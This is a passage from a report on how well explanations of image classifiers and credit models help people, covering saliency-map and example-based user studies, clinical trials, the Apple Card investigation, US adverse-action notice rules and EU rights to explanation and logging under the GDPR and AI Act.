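| Grad-CAM map | 72.6% | 60.6% |
| Extremal Perturbation map | 73.9% | 56.7% |
| Map of the most prominent object | 72.1% | 61.7% |
| Three nearest examples | 76.1% | 57.2% |

On ImageNet, the nearest examples worked best, and Grad-CAM was no better than the placebo. On dog breeds, people did significantly worse than with no explanation when they were given the nearest examples or Extremal Perturbation, which searches for the pixels that most support the label. Someone who rejected every label would have been right about 67% of the time, more often than any group judging dog breeds.

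The nearest examples helped people spot a wrong label when it belonged to a visibly different category. If the network called a bee-eater a lorikeet, the pictures of lorikeets showed a blue and orange pattern that the bird in the photograph lacked. But if the network confused two similar breeds of dog, the examples looked almost exactly like the dog in the photograph and seemed to confirm the wrong label.

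Nguyen and colleagues also estimated how people would do on ordinary photographs, without adversarial examples and with easy and hard cases in their natural proportions. They compared people with software that accepted any label whose confidence exceeded a fixed threshold. On ImageNet, the software was right 80.8% of the time, people shown only the label and confidence 84.8%, and people shown saliency maps up to 88.8%. People shown the placebo also scored at least about six percentage points higher than the software, so the benefit of a map may not come from information about the classifier. They tended to reject more labels, which helped them catch mistakes.

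On ordinary dog photographs, the software was right 81.1% of the time. People with nearest examples were right 82.9% of the time, and all the other groups did worse than the software. About 71% of these photographs are ones that the network labels correctly and with high confidence. In the first comparison, where most labels were wrong, nearest examples hurt performance. That result is more relevant to an O-contrast, because if two near-identical photographs of one breed get different labels, at least one label must be wrong.

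Developers often score saliency maps automatically instead of testing them on people. Nguyen and colleagues checked three common scores of how well the bright area of a map matches a hand-drawn box around the object. For Grad-CAM on ImageNet, the scores correlated at only 0.15 to 0.22 with how often people judged the image correctly. For Grad-CAM on dogs, and for Extremal Perturbation on both collections, the correlations were between −0.12 and 0.07. These scores measure location rather than faithfulness, but Müller cites studies in which automatic measures of faithfulness also did not match how well people performed.

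A small follow-up tested 11 machine-learning researchers. The six with nearest examples were right 76.7% of the time, and the five with Grad-CAM 68.0%.

### Predicting which image scores higher

Shitole, Li and colleagues (2020), in *One Explanation is Not Enough*, set a task much closer to an O-contrast. They showed 60 engineering students a photograph and two copies of it with different parts covered, and asked them to predict which copy the network would more confidently assign to the original class.

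One group used Grad-CAM and another used a different kind of saliency map, I-GOS. The third used a structured attention graph, which takes three steps to build:

1. Divide the photograph into 49 patches.
2. Search for small groups of patches that keep at least 90% of the network's original confidence when everything else is covered. Select up to three groups that overlap as little as possible.
3. Remove one patch at a time from each group, and show the network's confidence after each removal.

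Students answered an average of 5.3 out of ten questions correctly with Grad-CAM, 5.4 with I-GOS and 8.6 with the graph. Guessing would give about 5. Students with saliency maps were about as confident in their wrong answers as in their right ones. Those with the graph were less confident when they were wrong, but the graph took longer to read.

Like a table of hybrids, the graph shows the score for several combinations of parts, so readers don't have to work out from a single map how the parts act together. The test favoured the graph because the questions were about covering patches, which is what the graph shows. Students could also click on either copy to highlight the relevant part of the graph. Another group without that feature scored lower, but still significantly higher than the students with saliency maps.

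Both copies came from the same photograph and differed only in which parts were covered. Real pairs are harder to compare. In *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks*, Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues (2020) asked 64 people to predict whether a network would detect a cat or a horse in a new photograph. For each new photograph, participants saw 12 training photographs with similar embeddings. The network had correctly detected the animal in six of these, wrongly reported it in three, and missed it in three.

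Participants therefore saw similar cases with both outputs, but they predicted correctly only 55.1% of the time without saliency maps and 60.7% with them. Guessing would give 50%. The maps helped them name specific features that the network responded to. Even with a map for each case, though, participants couldn't reliably work out what separated the cases with one output from those with the other.

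### Choosing better examples for non-experts

The closest examples aren't always the most useful. *Feature-Guided Neighbor Selection for Non-Expert Evaluation of Model Predictions* (Ford and Keane, 2025) tested this with handwritten digits in Kannada, an Indian script that its 98 participants were not expected to know. Participants judged whether the network had classified each of 36 digits correctly. Half were misclassified, and each was shown with three training examples from the predicted class.

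One group saw ordinary nearest neighbours, and the other saw examples chosen for being typical of the class. To find the typical examples, Ford and Keane made a typical image for each class by taking the median of each pixel over all the training images in that class. They used LIME and a related method to find the parts of the image that mattered most for the class, then chose the examples that differed least from the typical image in those parts.

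| Measure | Nearest examples | Typical examples |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate judgements | 65% | 70% |
| Rating of wrong outputs (1 = surely wrong, 5 = surely right) | 2.83 | 2.49 |
| Rating of right outputs (same scale) | 4.35 | 4.33 |
| Time per digit | 15.7 seconds | 12.9 seconds |

Typical examples made mistakes easier to see without making people doubt correct outputs. But the two groups did not differ significantly in their ratings of the examples' helpfulness, their trust in the system or their satisfaction, so ratings alone would not have revealed the improvement. The study had no group without examples, so it doesn't show whether either kind is better than none.

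The selection formula compares training images with the typical image, not with the digit the user is asking about. The examples therefore show what the predicted class usually looks like, which helps users spot an error but doesn't explain why the network made it.

### Clinical evidence

In 2023, the medical journal *JAMA* published a randomised study of 457 hospital clinicians in the United States. They read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, looked at chest X-rays and judged whether the cause was pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease. Without AI, they were right 73.0% of the time. They then saw predictions from a standard model and from deliberately biased models, with or without image-based explanations.

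| Model | Change in accuracy without explanations | Change in accuracy with explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

The explanations reduced the harm from biased models by 2.3 points, which was not statistically significant. The 95% confidence interval runs from −2.7 to 7.2 points, so explanations might undo more than half of the harm or make it slightly worse. According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, the explanations highlighted irrelevant evidence, such as low bone density in patients over 80. Müller found the most consistent benefits when people used explanations to find bias, but these clinicians were trying to diagnose patients.

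Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues (2026), in *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, reviewed 51 studies of clinicians published up to November 2025. The table covers only the studies that measured each outcome directly:

| Outcome | Studies | Studies with a positive result |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding | 33 | 25 |
| Trust | 33 | 24 |
| Diagnostic decisions | 34 | 23 |
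| Practical usefulness | 22 | 20 |
| Safety, such as not following wrong advice | 6 | 2 |

The positive results should be read with caution. About two-thirds of the studies had ten or fewer clinicians, and Ud Din and colleagues rated only eight of the 51 as having a low risk of bias. Some studies also compared AI plus explanations with no AI, so the improvement may come from the AI's prediction rather than the explanations. In one of the stronger studies, 35 neurosurgeons diagnosed brain scans with 82.5% accuracy alone, 87.7% with AI, and 88.5% with AI and SmoothGrad maps. The gain from adding the maps was not statistically significant, and when surgeons changed their minds after seeing the maps, the change was wrong 31% of the time.

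Two other results in the review are equally discouraging. When 45 emergency physicians received AI predictions with Grad-CAM maps during their normal work, they didn't change their diagnoses. In a study of 28 clinicians diagnosing breast cancer, more detailed explanations lowered accuracy. Ud Din and colleagues also discuss an experiment with 92 radiologists, which they excluded from the main review because people designed the explanations by hand. In that experiment, saliency maps did not make the radiologists less likely to follow wrong advice.

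Examples did better, though the evidence is more limited. Showing similar past cases raised the accuracy of 16 clinicians from 78.8% to 80.9%. In a study of ten clinicians, showing evidence for and against a diagnosis improved accuracy and helped them judge when to trust the AI. Ud Din and colleagues suggest that such explanations work because people have to compare alternatives instead of just looking at a highlighted area. If so, asking an O-contrast may itself help people think critically about an output.

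*Evaluation of a Deep Learning and XAI based Facial Phenotyping Tool*, a 2025 study of a tool that identifies genetic syndromes from faces, gives weak evidence that explanations can help with errors. Confidence fell by an average of 0.154 after wrong predictions with an explanation and by 0.056 after wrong predictions without one. It also rose more after correct predictions with an explanation than after those without. The uncertainty was large, and the researchers call for a bigger study.

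A model's confidence is another warning sign, and is much easier to provide. *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* (2026) reports that, as of November 2026, no earlier study was known to have tested whether explanations detect individual errors better than confidence does when a classifier moves to a new hospital.

### People reading logs

These user studies tested saliency maps and examples, but not decision logs. In other projects, experts marked faulty steps in AI agents' logs and sometimes disagreed, but those projects did not compare people with and without logs.

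The Tempe investigation shows that specialists can reconstruct a failure from detailed records, but they had months and could compare several independent sources. A refused loan applicant with a single log entry has much less to work with. A direct test would be to give people two similar cases with different outputs, let some of them replay the decisions with changes, and measure how often each group finds the cause of the difference.

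### What practitioners report

Moshkovitz and colleagues asked 34 researchers and practitioners about a recent project in which they had used explanations. Feature attribution was the most common choice, used by 70.6%, but respondents named 16 different techniques. When asked how they had chosen a method, 52.9% mentioned ease of use or good documentation, 47.1% mentioned popularity, and only 29.4% mentioned rigorous research.

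To evaluate explanations, 44.1% of respondents compared them with expert knowledge, which tests whether an explanation is plausible rather than whether it is faithful. Only 11.8%, or four people, ran a user study. The share who said they did not know how to check an explanation's quality was also 44.1%, as was the share who had difficulty explaining the results to end users.

Yet 44.1% also said explanations had helped significantly, and another 32.4% said they had helped moderately. These answers may be right, since many respondents used explanations to debug models or understand data, and Müller's review also found that explanations helped people find bias. But people who found explanations useful may have been more willing to answer the survey. Moshkovitz and colleagues also cite earlier research in which practitioners were enthusiastic about explanations they had misunderstood.

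## Explanations and records required by law

US and EU rules on automated decisions mostly entitle people to an explanation of their own result, not an explanation of why someone similar got a better one. Comparisons matter more in discrimination law, where unequal treatment of similar people may be the first sign of bias. Complaints in 2019 about a new credit card raised both issues.

### The Apple Card complaints

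In November 2019, a technology entrepreneur wrote on Twitter that Apple Card had offered him a credit limit 20 times his wife's. They filed joint tax returns and lived in a community property state, where the law treats most of what spouses acquire during marriage as shared. A co-founder of Apple described a similar gap. The entrepreneur blamed sex discrimination and complained that a customer service agent couldn't explain the difference. Goldman Sachs, the bank that made the credit decisions, reviewed both couples' files and within days raised the women's limits to match their husbands'.

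For its *Report on Apple Card Investigation* (2021), the New York State Department of Financial Services looked for two kinds of discrimination. Disparate treatment means deliberately using a characteristic such as sex. Disparate impact means applying a policy that looks neutral but produces unequal results for a protected group. The department ran a regression analysis on data for nearly 400,000 New York applicants and found no evidence of either. Women and men with equivalent credit characteristics had similar outcomes.

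For each person who had complained to the department, the bank also identified the factors behind its decision, such as credit score, debts, income and missed payments. Many of these people believed that spouses who share finances should get the same terms, but the spouses typically had different credit scores. In some couples, only one spouse's name was on the mortgage. In others, one spouse had several credit cards and a line of credit, while the other had a single card.

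These findings don't fully answer the entrepreneur's question. A regression can show whether women did worse on average than men with similar records, but not why one woman got a twentieth of her husband's limit. A difference between two files also doesn't prove that the difference affected the outcome, as the example of the two cities with cholera showed. The department writes only that such differences can lead to different offers.

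Comparing the two files directly would settle more. Suppose that a husband's and wife's files are identical except for their mortgage records and credit cards. The bank could run its model on every combination. The limits here are invented:

| Mortgage record | Credit cards | Credit limit |
|---|---|---|
| None (wife) | One (wife) | $1,000 |
| Ten years (husband) | One (wife) | $12,000 |
| None (wife) | Several (husband) | $3,000 |
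| Ten years (husband) | Several (husband) | $20,000 |

The mortgage record matters most. Separate lists of feature scores might not reveal this, because each list would compare one spouse with an average applicant. The couple's joint income could top both lists, although it can't explain the gap because it is the same for both spouses. Comparing the spouses directly could also show the wife that, if her name is in fact on the mortgage, the missing record cost her $11,000 of credit. The department cites a 2013 Federal Trade Commission study in which 5% of consumers had credit reports with errors serious enough to make borrowing more expensive.

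A comparison of two people can't rule out disparate impact, though. If fewer women than men have their names on mortgages, a model that gives higher scores to applicants with mortgage records could disadvantage women as a group. Detecting that requires data on many applicants, which the department used.

The bank had no legal duty to explain the gap to the couple. According to the department, the law requires lenders to explain refusals but not the size of a credit limit. The department did criticise the bank's customer service and lack of transparency, including a rule that made customers wait six months before appealing against their terms. The bank dropped that rule after the complaints.

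In June 2020, Apple and Goldman Sachs also launched Path to Apple Card, which gives some refused applicants a list of steps, such as reducing card debt, and promises approval if they complete them. By March 2021, more than 70,000 people had enrolled and nearly 5,000 had obtained a card. The list is a counterfactual explanation, but such explanations ordinarily come without a promise of approval, so the lender may have changed its model by the time the applicant has made the suggested changes.

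### Reasons for a credit refusal in the United States

A US lender that refuses credit must send the applicant a notice giving the "principal reasons". This duty dates from 1976 amendments to the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, and Regulation B, a federal rule, sets out the details. The duty also covers some unfavourable changes to existing credit and some refusals to increase it. According to Shanklin and colleagues, the requirement is meant to discourage discrimination by making lenders explain themselves, and to help applicants find out where they fell short or notice an error.

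According to the official interpretation of Regulation B, the reasons must accurately describe factors that the lender actually considered, and the lender may not leave out a principal reason. This is in effect a legal requirement of faithfulness. But the lender doesn't have to say how or why a factor counted against the applicant, and it can choose its own method of selecting reasons. In the interpretation's two examples, the lender compares the applicant's score on each factor with the average among either applicants who only just qualified or all applicants, then reports the factors with the largest shortfalls.

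A notice can meet these requirements and still leave an applicant unsure what to do. Applicant B's notice might list too little time in the job and too little savings, and it would not mention applicant A. Both the original lender and the second lender could send this notice, even though B would have to improve both to satisfy the original lender and only one to satisfy the second.

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which administers Regulation B, stated in 2022 that the duty to give accurate reasons applies in full to decisions made by complex algorithms. It withdrew its circulars on the subject in 2025, along with much of its other guidance. In April 2026, it published a final rule that removed the disparate impact test from Regulation B but kept the ban on disparate treatment and the duty to send notices.

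Shanklin and colleagues conclude that these changes did not affect the statute or the official interpretation they rely on. A lender that uses a deep network therefore still has to give accurate reasons for refusing credit. But someone who complains under Regulation B that women get worse terms would now have to show disparate treatment, although state law may still cover disparate impact.

### A bank's procedure for choosing the reasons

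Researchers at the US bank Wells Fargo proposed a way to choose the principal reasons using Shapley values, and the bank later applied for a patent on it. As Shanklin and colleagues describe it, the procedure has five steps:

1. Group related features into factors that a notice can name, such as credit history.
2. Choose a reference profile that the model would approve.
3. Convert the predicted probability of default, p, into a score, log(p/(1 − p)), and calculate how much higher the applicant's score is than the reference profile's.
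4. Divide this difference among the factors using Shapley values, with the reference profile as the baseline.
5. Put the factors with the largest shares in the notice.

Shanklin and colleagues consider it justified to use someone who only just qualifies as the reference profile. The Wells Fargo researchers' procedure allows this, since one of its options is the point on the approval boundary closest to the applicant. But their illustration uses a favourable profile at the 75th percentile of every feature, which could produce misleading reasons. An applicant whose savings already match those of people who just qualify might be told that their savings are too low, because a much stronger applicant has more.

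Ranking the reasons by Shapley value is harder to justify. Shanklin and colleagues give an example with four factors. A short credit history and high utilisation (using much of one's available credit) together add 4 to the score, but neither adds anything alone. Missed payments add 3 and recent credit applications add 2.5, regardless of the other factors.

| Factor | Shapley value | Fall in score if only this factor improves |
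|---|---|---|
| Missed payments | 3 | 3 |
| Recent credit applications | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Short credit history | 2 | 4 |
| High utilisation | 2 | 4 |

A notice limited to two reasons would list missed payments and recent applications, but improving either of the other two factors would help the applicant more. If the utilisation figure were wrong, nothing in the notice would prompt the applicant to check it.

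Ranking factors by the effect of changing each one alone has the same weakness as occlusion, because it assigns no effect to either of two bad factors when each is enough to trigger a penalty. Shanklin and colleagues therefore don't propose a replacement rule, but they argue that a lender using Shapley values needs to explain why the largest shares should determine what the applicant learns.

### The Dun & Bradstreet ruling

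The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right to meaningful information about the logic behind certain fully automated decisions. The EU Court of Justice clarified this right in February 2025 in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, case C-203/22. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet rated the customer's finances as too weak.

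The Court ruled that the customer was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data to reach the result. The explanation has to be concise and easy to understand. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough, so a company can't meet the duty by handing over its model or a raw decision log. A convincing account of how such models usually work would not be enough either, because the explanation has to describe what the company actually did.

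The Court also suggested that it might be enough to tell people the extent to which different data about them would have led to a different result. This is close to a counterfactual explanation. For instance, a lender could tell applicant C, who has two years in the job and no savings, that three months of savings would have led to approval.

The Court mentioned this as one possibility but did not require it. It also leaves companies free to choose which change to report. The experiments on cherry-picked counterfactuals showed that a company can use that freedom to hide the role of a sensitive feature such as gender.

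Under the ruling, a company that believes an explanation would reveal trade secrets or another person's protected data must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or the court, which then weighs the competing rights. B therefore has no automatic right to see A's application, but an authority could in principle examine both applications and decide how much to tell B about the difference.

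### The right to an explanation under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, creates a further right to an explanation in Article 86. It applies when an organisation bases a decision on the output of a high-risk AI system, even if a person made the final choice. Annex III of the Act lists the high-risk uses, which include assessing creditworthiness and some uses in employment and education. According to the text in RGPD's *Right to explanation of individual decision-making*, the decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the affected person must consider that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights.

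That person can then ask for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision. The deployer, the organisation that uses the system, must provide these explanations. Mahale points out that the provider, which built the system and usually knows more about its internal workings, owes the person nothing under this article.

How much the deployer has to explain is debatable. On Mahale's narrow reading, the article covers how much the system's output counted and what the organisation decided, but not how the system produced that output. On this reading, a lender could tell B, from a decision log alone, that the model's score was 0, that approval requires more than 0.5 and that staff followed the result.

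The European consumer organisation BEUC expects more, arguing in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that the information must enable people to challenge decisions effectively. B could hardly do that without knowing which figures led to the score. To identify those figures, the lender would need an attribution, a counterfactual explanation or a replay with changed figures.

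### The duty to keep logs

Article 12 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to record events automatically. The logs must help identify risks, let the provider monitor the system after release, and let the deployer monitor its operation. Mahale finds that none of these purposes requires a record of which component produced a particular result.

The article sets minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces at a distance. It sets none for credit scoring, so a log might meet the requirement but lack details needed to compare A with B, or details needed by an authority with a right of access to the logs.

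A technical standard could eventually fill this gap. However, the European Commission has asked the European standards bodies only for specifications that cover everything in Article 12, which has little detail on what logs must contain. A draft standard on logging was open for comment until August 20, 2026, but drafts at that stage are not public.

Providers and deployers must keep the logs under their control for at least six months, although financial institutions keep theirs under existing rules for financial records. Providers must keep the technical documentation, which describes the system in general, for ten years. If an employer's system shortlists one job candidate in January and rejects a similar one in August, the employer may have lawfully deleted the January log needed to compare the two decisions by the time the second candidate complains.

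Mahale proposes a stricter standard for AI agents, with several levels. At the first level above current requirements, the log shows which steps led to a decision and in what order. At the next, an investigator can change one step and rerun the others with their original randomness. Mahale writes that most monitoring tools already meet the first of these two levels, but that the Act does not require the second, which is needed to find out what caused an outcome.

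### When the EU rules apply

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed many of the duties for high-risk systems because technical standards were late and some national authorities were not ready. For the uses listed in Annex III, Sections 1 to 3 of the Act's Chapter III, which include the logging duty and the rules on keeping logs, now apply from December 2, 2027.

The European Commission's *Article 86* page places Article 86 in Chapter IX, to which the Act's general start date of August 2, 2026 applies. The law firm White & Case notes in *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* that the postponement is limited to Chapter III.

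| Provision | What it requires | Start date for Annex III uses |
|---|---|---|
| Article 86 | Deployers explain decisions to affected people | August 2, 2026 |
| Article 73(6) | Providers investigate serious incidents | August 2, 2026 |
| Article 12 | High-risk systems record events automatically | December 2, 2027 |
| Articles 19 and 26(6) | Providers and deployers keep logs for at least six months | December 2, 2027 |
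| Article 21(2) | Providers give authorities access to logs | December 2, 2027 |

The official text therefore supports Mahale's dates. For 16 months, people have a right to an explanation and providers must investigate serious incidents, but the Act does not yet require anyone to keep the logs that could support an explanation or an investigation.

Another provision makes it less certain that people can already use the right. Under Article 111(2), as amended in 2026, the Act covers high-risk systems that were in use before Chapter III's start date only if their design changes significantly on or after that date. Read literally, this excludes every Annex III system in use today from Article 86, because the start date for those systems is December 2, 2027. A lender could then keep an existing model outside both the logging duty and the right to an explanation until it significantly redesigned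 the model. Systems intended for public authorities would have to comply by August 2, 2030, even without a redesign.

The wording favours the literal reading, because the exemption refers to "operators", a term that includes deployers. However, this reading would leave Article 86 with almost no effect for its first 16 months, which makes the earlier start date hard to explain. The preamble also describes the exemption mainly as a way to give providers time and let them keep selling an unchanged product, whereas Article 86 imposes a duty on deployers.

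The GDPR right in the Dun & Bradstreet case does not depend on these dates. A person refused credit by a fully automated system can already use it, even if the lender's model is years old.
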